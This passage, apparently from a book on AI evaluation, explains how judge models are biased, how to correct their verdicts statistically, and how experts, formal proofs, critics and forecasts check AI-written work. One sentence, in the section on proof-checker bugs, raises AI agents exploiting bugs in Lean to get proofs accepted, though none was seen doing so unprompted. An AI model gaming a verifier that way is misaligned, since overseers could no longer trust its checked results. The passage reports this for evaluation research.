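If each of the insurer's three specialists spends ten minutes on a letter, grading 400 letters takes 200 hours. A judge model, an AI model used as a grader, can grade thousands of letters a day for very little money. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five models from 2026. But the insurer can't use the judge's verdicts to certify anything until it knows how often they are wrong.

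### How a judge model works

The judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the output and instructions for grading. For a refusal letter, the prompt would include the claim file, the letter and the rubric. It could also require the judge to quote the sentence that gives the appeal deadline before reaching a verdict, so that a person can check the verdict more easily. Some prompts include a reference answer, as in answer matching.

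*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which made the method popular, describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, since 20 systems make 190 pairs. Scoring answers one at a time can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the tester changes the judge model. The insurer needs a verdict on each answer for its certificate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews newer judges that run their own checks. Such a judge might look up the clause in the policy instead of relying on the prompt.

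### What sways a judge

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven judge models for nine biases. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then checked whether a model's verdict changed when they altered something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. A model may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, so they subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated a prompt.

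Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for any of the five models from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while the newer models penalized them, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer because it was padded. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the new models about as much as the old ones. When the task was to pick the clearer of two correct answers, padding and emotional rewriting lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points on average.

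Some of that drop may be justified. An angry rewrite can make an answer less clear, and nobody checked the rewrites by hand for this study. Still, the finding should worry an insurer that wants to grade refusal letters, whose tone varies a lot and is part of what the specialists assess.

The study also covered eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. A typical one costs about 1/37 as much as a 2026 language model. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the order effect, but not the tone effect.

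An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, but it also had the strongest preference for one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time.

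A judge's agreement with people can also look better than it is. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, models that agreed with human experts about 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 after correction for chance. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, the correction would lower 85% agreement only to about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 85% leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties. A good result on one test also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognize correct answers.

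A judge may also favor its own answers. This is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies the same problem among models from one family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a label naming the judge or another model as an answer's author biases the verdict. The insurer can hide the names and choose a judge from a different company than the letter writer.

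Using several judges is of limited help because they can share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI judges' and people's ratings of how wordy some responses were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the responses' length, compared with 0.44 for people's, so the judges were closer to counting words.

Adjusting for a known bias by formula is not safe either. Two of the recent studies disagree about how length affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models favored longer answers and that Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a correction for length helped on one dataset but made results worse on two others, where the longer answers were in fact better.

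### Judging with and without the right answer

An unbiased judge can still fail because it doesn't know the answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured this with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which researchers are still developing. A program calculated the answers from a database of 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some answers were a figure from one paper, and others were a count, a median or a trend across many papers.

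Six systems answered every question, which gave 4,530 answers. All six used the same small model, Qwen3-14B, but differed in how they got information. One had no sources, four searched the text of papers in various ways, and the sixth also queried the database using SQL, a database language. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were right.

Three judges then graded all the answers under three conditions: with the reference answer and the permitted margin of error, with the material the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer.

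| Judge | Information provided | Agreement with ground truth | Corrected for chance | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy reported (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
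| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 88.4% | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 85.0% | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 49.2% | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

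With the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes and put the six systems in the right order. Without it, the retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages can't establish a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. These wrong answers often quoted a real efficiency from the paper, but for a different cell.

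Without a reference answer or retrieved material, the two smaller judges ranked the system with no sources first, although it was the worst of the six and right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Each judge was either the model that wrote those answers or a close relative of it, so the judges may make the same factual errors.

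Opus had the most trouble judging the system that queried the database. Given only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and put the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. When Opus could also see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, because it detected some faults, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of the required median. With the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

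The table shows that Opus, with the retrieved material, reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%. This is very close to the true accuracy only because Opus rejected about as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. With the same error rates, it would report an accuracy of about 61% for a system that is right 90% of the time.

These questions are harder for a judge to grade than the insurer's letters, because the claim file contains the reason for the refusal and the policy contains the deadline. The insurer could also supply the correct reason and deadline as reference answers, which would make that part of the grading reliable but wouldn't help with tone or clarity.

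### Correcting the judge's average

The insurer can deal with all these errors together, without identifying their causes, by having people grade some of the same letters. Let J be the judge's verdict on a letter and H the specialists' verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average that the insurer wants is

E[H] = E[J] − E[J − H]

The first term on the right is the judge's pass rate, and the second is its average excess over the specialists. The judge can grade thousands of letters, so the insurer can estimate the first term precisely. It estimates the second from a random sample that both the judge and the specialists have graded:

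corrected pass rate = judge's average on the large set − average of (J − H) on the sample

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes the result less precise.

Suppose the insurer is considering System H, a new letter-writing system (the figures are invented). The judge grades 5,000 of its letters and passes 84%. The judge and the specialists both grade another 200, chosen at random, and the specialists don't see the judge's verdicts:

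| | Specialists pass | Specialists fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 150 | 18 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 26 |

The judge wrongly passes 18 of the 200 letters (9%) and wrongly fails 6 (3%). It therefore overstates the pass rate by 6 points, and the corrected rate is 84% − 6 points = 78%.

The margin of error combines the uncertainty of the two terms. J − H is 1 for 9% of the letters, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error is

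√(0.84 × 0.16/5,000 + 0.1164/200) ≈ 0.0247

which gives a 95% interval of 78% plus or minus 4.8 points. With the 200 human verdicts alone, the estimate would also be 78% in this example, but the margin would be 5.7 points. To get a margin of 4.8 points without the judge, the specialists would have to grade about 280 letters, so the judge was worth about 80 extra labels. At half an hour of specialists' time per letter, it saved them 40 hours.

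Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 letters. If the judge graded a million letters instead of 5,000, the margin would fall only to 4.7 points.

The insurer can get a slightly more precise estimate by taking a weighted average of the corrected figure and the figure from the human verdicts alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the formula for the best weights. Here it puts about 68% of the weight on the corrected figure, which reduces the margin to about 4.5 points and raises the judge's value to about 120 extra labels. With the best weights, a poor judge can't make the estimate less precise than the human verdicts alone, though in practice the insurer has to estimate the weights from the same 200 letters.

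### Why a judge saves at most about half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no better than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A tester who would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least about 500 with such a judge.

The theorem assumes that every output either passes or fails, that the human labels are correct, and that the tester picks the outputs for people to grade at random. "No better" means that the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score. The theorem also covers only corrections that are right on average and treat the judge as a black box, without modeling which tasks it is more likely to misjudge.

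The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result that limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Only three things are unknown: the system's score, how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones. Dorner and colleagues calculate the bound for these three unknowns and find that the weighted correction already reaches it. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels are worth at most

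n/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

The second step is to find the highest possible value of ρ² when the judge is no better than the system. Dorner and colleagues work through every combination of error rates that meets this condition and show that ρ² can't exceed one half. Suppose a system produces 10 bad outputs in 1,000 and the judge disagrees with people on 10 in 1,000. At best, the judge catches all 10 bad outputs and also fails 10 good ones, which gives a ρ² of about 0.495, close to the limit. Because the judge makes as many errors as the system does, people still have to find out how many of the outputs it fails are actually bad.

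System H is an easier case. The judge agrees with the specialists on 88% of its letters, and only 78% of the letters are acceptable, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Dorner and colleagues also give a bound for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the system, with ε less than 1, the labels are worth at most 2/ε times as much. Here ε is 12/22, which would allow a factor of 3.7, but the judge's correlation with the specialists allows only 1.6.

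Now suppose the provider improves the system until 95% of its letters are acceptable, while the judge still agrees with the specialists on 88%. With that rate of agreement, a judge could make 200 labels as informative as at most about 270 labels without a judge. Judges therefore help least with the best systems, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to want certified. A judge that passed every letter would agree with the specialists 95% of the time but would not reduce the number of labels needed.

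In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of its verdict helped a little.

There are several ways around the theorem. One is to make the judge's job easier than the system's by giving the judge a reference answer. Another is to choose which outputs people grade, as CELEUS does by checking doubtful outputs more often. Grouping the tasks by subject can also help if the judge is stronger than the system in some subjects, but Dorner and colleagues found this was rare on MMLU. With Claude judging GPT-4, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two in only 6 of 57 subjects.

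A later method allows estimates to be somewhat biased, or wrong on average, so that they vary less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, and uses the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. This reduced average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the method also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 10% more labels. A certificate based on this method would have to allow for the bias, which could push the stated level above the true one.

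### Testing against a required level

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for cases where a tester only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below an agreed limit. The tester calculates how many outputs the judge would be expected to fail if the system were exactly at the limit, then checks whether the judge failed clearly fewer.

Let α be the highest failure rate that the contract allows, t the share of bad letters that the judge fails, and f the share of good letters that it fails. For a system exactly at the limit, the judge should fail a share of

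α′ = f + (t − f)α

On the 200 shared letters, the judge failed 26 of the 44 bad ones, so t is about 59%, and 6 of the 156 good ones, so f is about 4%. If the contract allows 30% of letters to be unacceptable, α′ is about 20.4%. System H passes if the judge's failure rate on the large set is below

α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/5,000 + α² × t(1 − t)/44 + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/156)

The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large set, and the other two account for the uncertainty about t and f. The result is about 16.2%. The judge failed 16% of the 5,000 letters, so System H narrowly passes.

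Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly passing a system is at most the chosen level, here 5%, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. The real chance can therefore exceed 5% when people have labeled few outputs, although they describe the result as control of the error with finite samples. The formula relies on the normal approximation, and they suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement for very small samples or rare failures.

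They also derive a condition for when the test is more likely to pass a good system than human labels alone are. With r for the system's true failure rate and large samples, it is

(t − f)² > [α² × t(1 − t)/r + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)]

The insurer's judge doesn't meet this condition. The left side is about 0.31 and the right side about 0.71, mainly because the judge misses 41% of the bad letters. To meet it, the judge would have to catch about 78% of them instead of 59%.

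At a 5% chance of error, this test would let the insurer certify that just over 70% of System H's letters are acceptable. The 200 human verdicts alone would support a figure of about 73%, and the correction by subtraction about 74%. Feng and colleagues also found that versions of prediction-powered inference usually outperformed their test in experiments. They present the test's advantage as diagnostic, since it shows which kind of error makes a judge unsuitable.

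If the insurer knew t and f exactly, the same 5,000 verdicts would support a claim of about 76%. Feng and colleagues call this loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "oracle gap", and none of the practical methods they tested closed it. More human labels would narrow the gap, and so would reliable prior knowledge of the error rates.

A tester who tries several judges has to choose between them using letters that aren't in the test, as when choosing between versions of a system.

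### Trusting a single verdict

The insurer can't tell from a corrected average which of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but it can choose to accept only those with high confidence, as it can with diagnosis codes. For comparisons of two answers, Jung and colleagues showed in 2024 how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate.

With more candidates, confidence becomes a poorer guide, because the judge has to divide its probability among all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into two stages. For example, System H might draft ten letters for each claim, and the judge has to pick the one the specialists would choose. First, conformal prediction produces a shortlist that contains the specialists' choice with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks a letter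 from the shortlist, but only if its confidence in that letter exceeds its confidence in the next best by a set margin. Otherwise, a person decides. The tester sets the margin using people's past choices, so that when the judge decides and the shortlist contains the specialists' choice, the judge picks a different letter at most a fraction ε of the time.

Among accepted verdicts, the rate of agreement with people is then at least

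(1 − ε)(1 − α)

When α and ε are both 5%, this is about 90%. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, because the calibration sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

It also depends on three assumptions: the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, people have a single favorite among the candidates, and the shortlist does not miss that favorite more often when the judge is more confident. Li and colleagues do not prove the third assumption, but they observed it in experiments on four datasets with up to 20 candidates per question. When the judge Qwen2.5-72B chose directly among summaries, the share of confidence levels in the wrong order rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20 (a random order would give 50%). With two stages, the share never exceeded 8% for any judge or dataset they report.

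As with diagnosis codes, the 90% is an average over the accepted verdicts. It also concerns only which draft people prefer, so if all ten drafts omit the appeal deadline, the judge can agree with the specialists and still pick an unacceptable letter.

### When the correction fails

All these methods treat the human verdicts as correct. If the specialists overlook a wrong policy clause in 4% of System H's letters and pass them, the corrected figure of 78% should have been 74%. The insurer can have other people recheck some of the 200 letters, as with the answer key for diagnosis codes.

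The correction is also valid only for the system and kind of task on which the tester measured it. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the letters from System G, which writes more warmly, and the insurer saves money by reusing the six-point correction it measured for System H. It would report 84%. If the judge passes too many warm letters and overstates System G's pass rate by 15 points, the true figure is 75%.

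A better system can even get a lower score. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. If every system under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, and more, the judge marks each additional right answer as wrong and so ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

The insurer therefore needs a new sample of human verdicts for each system, for each new kind of letter, such as refusals of dental claims, and whenever the judge changes. The judge may change without notice, because companies sometimes update the models they host without renaming them. The insurer can detect this by having the judge regrade a hundred old letters every month. If many more verdicts change than when an unchanged judge regrades letters, the old correction no longer applies.

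## Assessing work that experts cannot check

The corrections for an AI judge assume that the people who grade the sample are right. That assumption is reasonable for a refusal letter, which a specialist can compare with the claim file, but much less safe for a long research report, where even experts may miss mistakes.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts judge long reports written by AI research tools. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty for the tools to answer, chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, and judged 40 claims from each.

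A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, the researchers had planted an error in a sentence from the report, for example by reversing cause and effect. The other tests were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The students judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. Only 23 claims were true, so in at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, the students accepted a planted error.

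The insurer can use the same method. Suppose it has bought a ten-page AI report on why claims for back surgery have risen (the figures here are invented). Before its analysts review it, someone plants 20 errors in the report. The analysts find 12 of these, or 60%, along with 9 real errors. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, the report had about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, and about six remain undetected.

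### Auditing the disagreements

Huang and colleagues then improved the experts' answer key with a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts judge each claim.
2. An AI agent judges the same claims and gives evidence for its verdicts.
3. Where the agent disagrees with the key, an expert compares the reasons on both sides and decides whether to change the key.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised key.

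They did this three times, each time with a stronger agent. The key's accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. The extra rounds took the experts fairly little time because there was less to dispute each time. The first, unaided round took 65.5% of their time on the test claims.

In the first audit, the agent was right on 40 hidden claims where the expert had been wrong, and the expert accepted the correction on 32 of them. On another 23 claims, the expert had been right and the agent was wrong, and the agent misled the expert four times. Both were wrong on 16 more, and all 16 errors stayed in the key.

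Auditing only the disagreements also favors the agent, just as rechecking only the records that System A got "wrong" favors System A. To certify the agent, a tester should therefore score it on claims it hasn't helped to label. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Splitting the work into claims

Even if nobody can judge a whole report reliably, a reader may be able to check one claim at a time. The insurer could draw claims at random from many reports, have analysts trace each to its source, and certify the share that is right, using the same method as for diagnosis codes. But a high share of right claims doesn't guarantee a report without errors. If a report makes 200 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 13% (0.99^200).

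Checking claims also takes a lot of work. Huang and colleagues' benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 hours of expert time, or at least 25 minutes per claim. Software can do some of this, but the four conventional fact-checking tools in the study were only 52.5% to 58.5% accurate, while accepting every claim would have scored about 59%. These tools split sentences into small facts, or received facts already split, and compared each one with search results.

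One reason is that the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper, so a short extract isn't enough to check it. The researchers' own agent reads the full report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about each. It reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. But both versions had supplied evidence for earlier revisions of the key, so the key may be biased toward them.

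Splitting can also lose the argument that connects the facts. Suppose the insurer's report says that back surgery claims rose by 25% after a new hospital group joined its network, and concludes that the hospital group caused the rise. The increase and the date can both be correct even if the cause was a change in the insurer's approval rules. The checkers need to treat the causal conclusion as a separate claim, and they won't find the rule change if they check only what the report mentions.

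### Turning the work into a formal proof

In mathematics, a machine can check the whole argument, which is increasingly useful because AI now produces proofs faster than specialists can read them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Eight months later, the company released 722 manuscripts at once, with results on 372 problems.

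About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code, and the checker would have rejected a faithful Lean translation of the faulty argument. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal for research at this level.

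When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number n of at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy

a^n + b^n = c^n

A careless translation of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean might use Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without establishing the original theorem.

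Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A buyer who saw "includes Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

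On October 10, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that many of the papers still lacked some of the necessary checks, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Another AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the formal statement requires reading definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the mathematician who writes Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs.

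A formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. The formal theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. An AI system may still translate most papers faithfully, but a tester can't assume it has done so for a particular paper.

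The checker can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's trusted core and in other proof checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness, and in November mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

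Checking can require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

The insurer can't formalize its whole report, but a program can recalculate every percentage from the claims database. The analysts then have to check that the program counts the right thing. If the report is about operations performed and the program counts claims submitted, the program's answer can be irrelevant even if its arithmetic is correct.

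### Asking critics for specific errors

Verifying one alleged error is often easier than verifying a whole argument. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a specific objection that a verifier upholds within a fixed limit on effort. A critic can object that the answer contains an error, such as a step with a counterexample, or that it leaves out something a reader needs in order to check it. If a critic shows that the question is faulty, the testers drop it.

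Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question and its answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 questions in all. A question entered the test only if its author's own answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other seven models then answered it, and the author could criticize each answer. When a model defended its answer, the two could debate for up to five turns each, and the six models not involved voted on the objection. If they weren't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided.

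The researchers turned the results into rankings with the formula

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

where β is the strength of the answering model and θ is the difficulty of the question. On questions held back from the calculation, the formula predicted 92.2% of the outcomes, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' rankings in three mathematics contests. That is encouraging, but the eight models differed enormously in ability, which makes them easier to rank than a buyer's shortlist of similar models.

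Weak models settled disputes well enough that the rankings hardly changed when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o replaced the human adjudicators. The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for ground truth. The eight models' critiques agreed with it 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of their answers that it marked correct ranged from 16% to 99%.

The experiments cost about $3,300 in model fees, including preliminary studies, and took 90 hours of human work. The method produces a ranking but does not certify a level of accuracy. The share of answers that survive will overstate accuracy if the critics miss errors, and stronger critics may later refute an answer that has survived. The method also requires that someone be able to demonstrate any errors, so it suits mathematics and code better than questions of taste or fairness.

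For the back surgery report, the insurer could ask models from several companies to each find one serious error and cite the page number and the data that prove it. An analyst would check only those objections. This could reveal a cause the report omitted, which checking the report's own claims would not. For example, a critic could point to the change in the approval rules and show that claims rose right after it.

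### Looking for contradictions

A contradiction proves that something is wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. If claims rise from 4,000 to 5,000 on page 2 of the insurer's report but by 20% on page 7, at least one page is wrong, because going from 4,000 to 5,000 is a 25% increase. The insurer can also look for contradictions by asking the same question in different ways or giving it to several systems.

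Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions among the answers that nobody had proved wrong. They formed 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, and GPT-5.4 judged that the answers in 160 pairs (4.23%) couldn't both be true. Two answers that contradict each other must include at least one wrong answer, so if a share c of the pairs are contradictory, the average error rate across all the answers in the pairs is at least c/2, which here is about 2.1%.

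Counting incompatible answers gives only a minimum for the number of errors, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. In pairs of models that included GPT-3.5, 14% to 18% of the answers were incompatible, compared with 0% to 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The leading models may rarely contradict each other because they are usually right, but they would also agree if they had learned the same mistakes.

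A report can be consistent throughout and still be wrong. Suppose the system reads a database in which every claim appears twice. It reports a rise from 8,000 to 10,000 claims, correctly calculates an increase of 25%, and gives the same figures every time it is asked. Every count is double the true number, and comparing the report's pages will not reveal the error.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some work includes predictions that can be checked against later events. If the report gives a 70% chance that back surgery claims will exceed 5,500 next year, the insurer can count the claims when the year ends. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.09 if claims exceeded 5,500 and 0.49 if they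 didn't.

This rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

One outcome proves little about a forecast, since an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Even with 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance, typically between 61 and 79 will happen. By the time enough results are in, the provider may have replaced the system. The insurer could test the system on past years instead, but only if it can rule out contamination.

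The insurer's response to the forecast can also spoil the test. If it tightens its approval rules, claims may stay below 5,500, and nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. Even if claims do exceed 5,500, the report's explanation for the rise may be wrong.

Many questions never get a clear outcome. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, give the effectiveness of a policy and the relative quality of two products as examples. Ordinary prediction markets, where people bet on events, can't settle such questions. Hossain and colleagues propose a market in which traders also submit evidence, which then decides the result. For a bet on which of two AI models is better at a task, the evidence would be test questions with answers. If the models answer shares θ₁ and θ₂ of them correctly, the market declares the first model the winner with probability

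e^(θ₁/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ))

where τ controls how random the result is. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by withholding unfavorable questions, but it also makes the result less informative. With scores of 80% and 60%, the better model wins 88% of the time if τ is 0.1 but only 55% of the time if τ is 1. The proposal is theoretical, and it still needs someone to verify the submitted answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest an AI judge, whose verdicts traders could dispute by putting up money.

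### Paying evaluators by their agreement

If there is no outcome to wait for, the insurer could use peer prediction, which pays evaluators according to how well their verdicts match those of other evaluators. The simplest version pays two evaluators $1 each whenever they give the same verdict on a report. But both can earn the dollar every time by calling every report sound without reading it.

A better version subtracts the agreement that would arise anyway. Each evaluator earns $1 if both give the same verdict on the same report, and loses $1 if their verdicts on two different, randomly chosen reports match. In another invented example, half of all reports are sound, and each careful evaluator is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree 68% of the time on the same report (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time on different reports.

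| What both evaluators do | Agreement on the same report | Agreement on different reports | Average pay per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| Call every report sound | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| Approve reports with many citations | 95% | 50% | $0.45 |

Careful checking now pays better than approving everything. If one evaluator is careful and the other guesses, both earn nothing on average. The insurer can multiply the payments until they cover the cost of careful work. At 100 times these amounts, each careful evaluator would average $18 per report.

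The problem is in the last row of the table, where evaluators who only check whether a report has many citations earn two and a half times as much as careful evaluators, even if citations have nothing to do with whether a report is right. Half of the reports have many citations, and evaluators nearly always agree about which ones. The scheme assumes that evaluators judge many similar reports, don't coordinate, and expect each other to be honest. It also assumes that they make independent mistakes, and it pays them for mistakes they share.

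Shared mistakes are common in difficult work. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues found that second reviewers from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first reviewer or reached the same superficial judgment. AI judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Including a few reports with planted errors would help identify evaluators who only look at the citations, since they will approve some of these reports.

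Evaluators may also have a stake in the result. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check the evidence in their market, but found that its guarantees don't fully apply when the same people trade and verify each other's evidence. An evaluator who owns shares in the provider would have a similar conflict of interest.

### What each method misses

The methods miss different errors, so the insurer can combine several. For the back surgery report, it could recalculate the figures, ask critics to identify missing causes, and plant errors to see how many its analysts overlook.

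| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Error that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-then-score | Which verdicts in an answer key don't hold up against new evidence | Expert time, mostly for the first key | One that both the expert and the agent miss |
| Splitting into claims | The share of individual claims that are right | At least 25 minutes of expert time per claim in Huang and colleagues' study | A missing cause or a false link between true facts |
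| Formal proof | That the formal statement follows from its assumptions | Translation, computing power and reading the statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Specific criticism | That an answer contains a demonstrated error, or has survived these critics | Model fees and people to settle disputes | One that no critic finds or can demonstrate |
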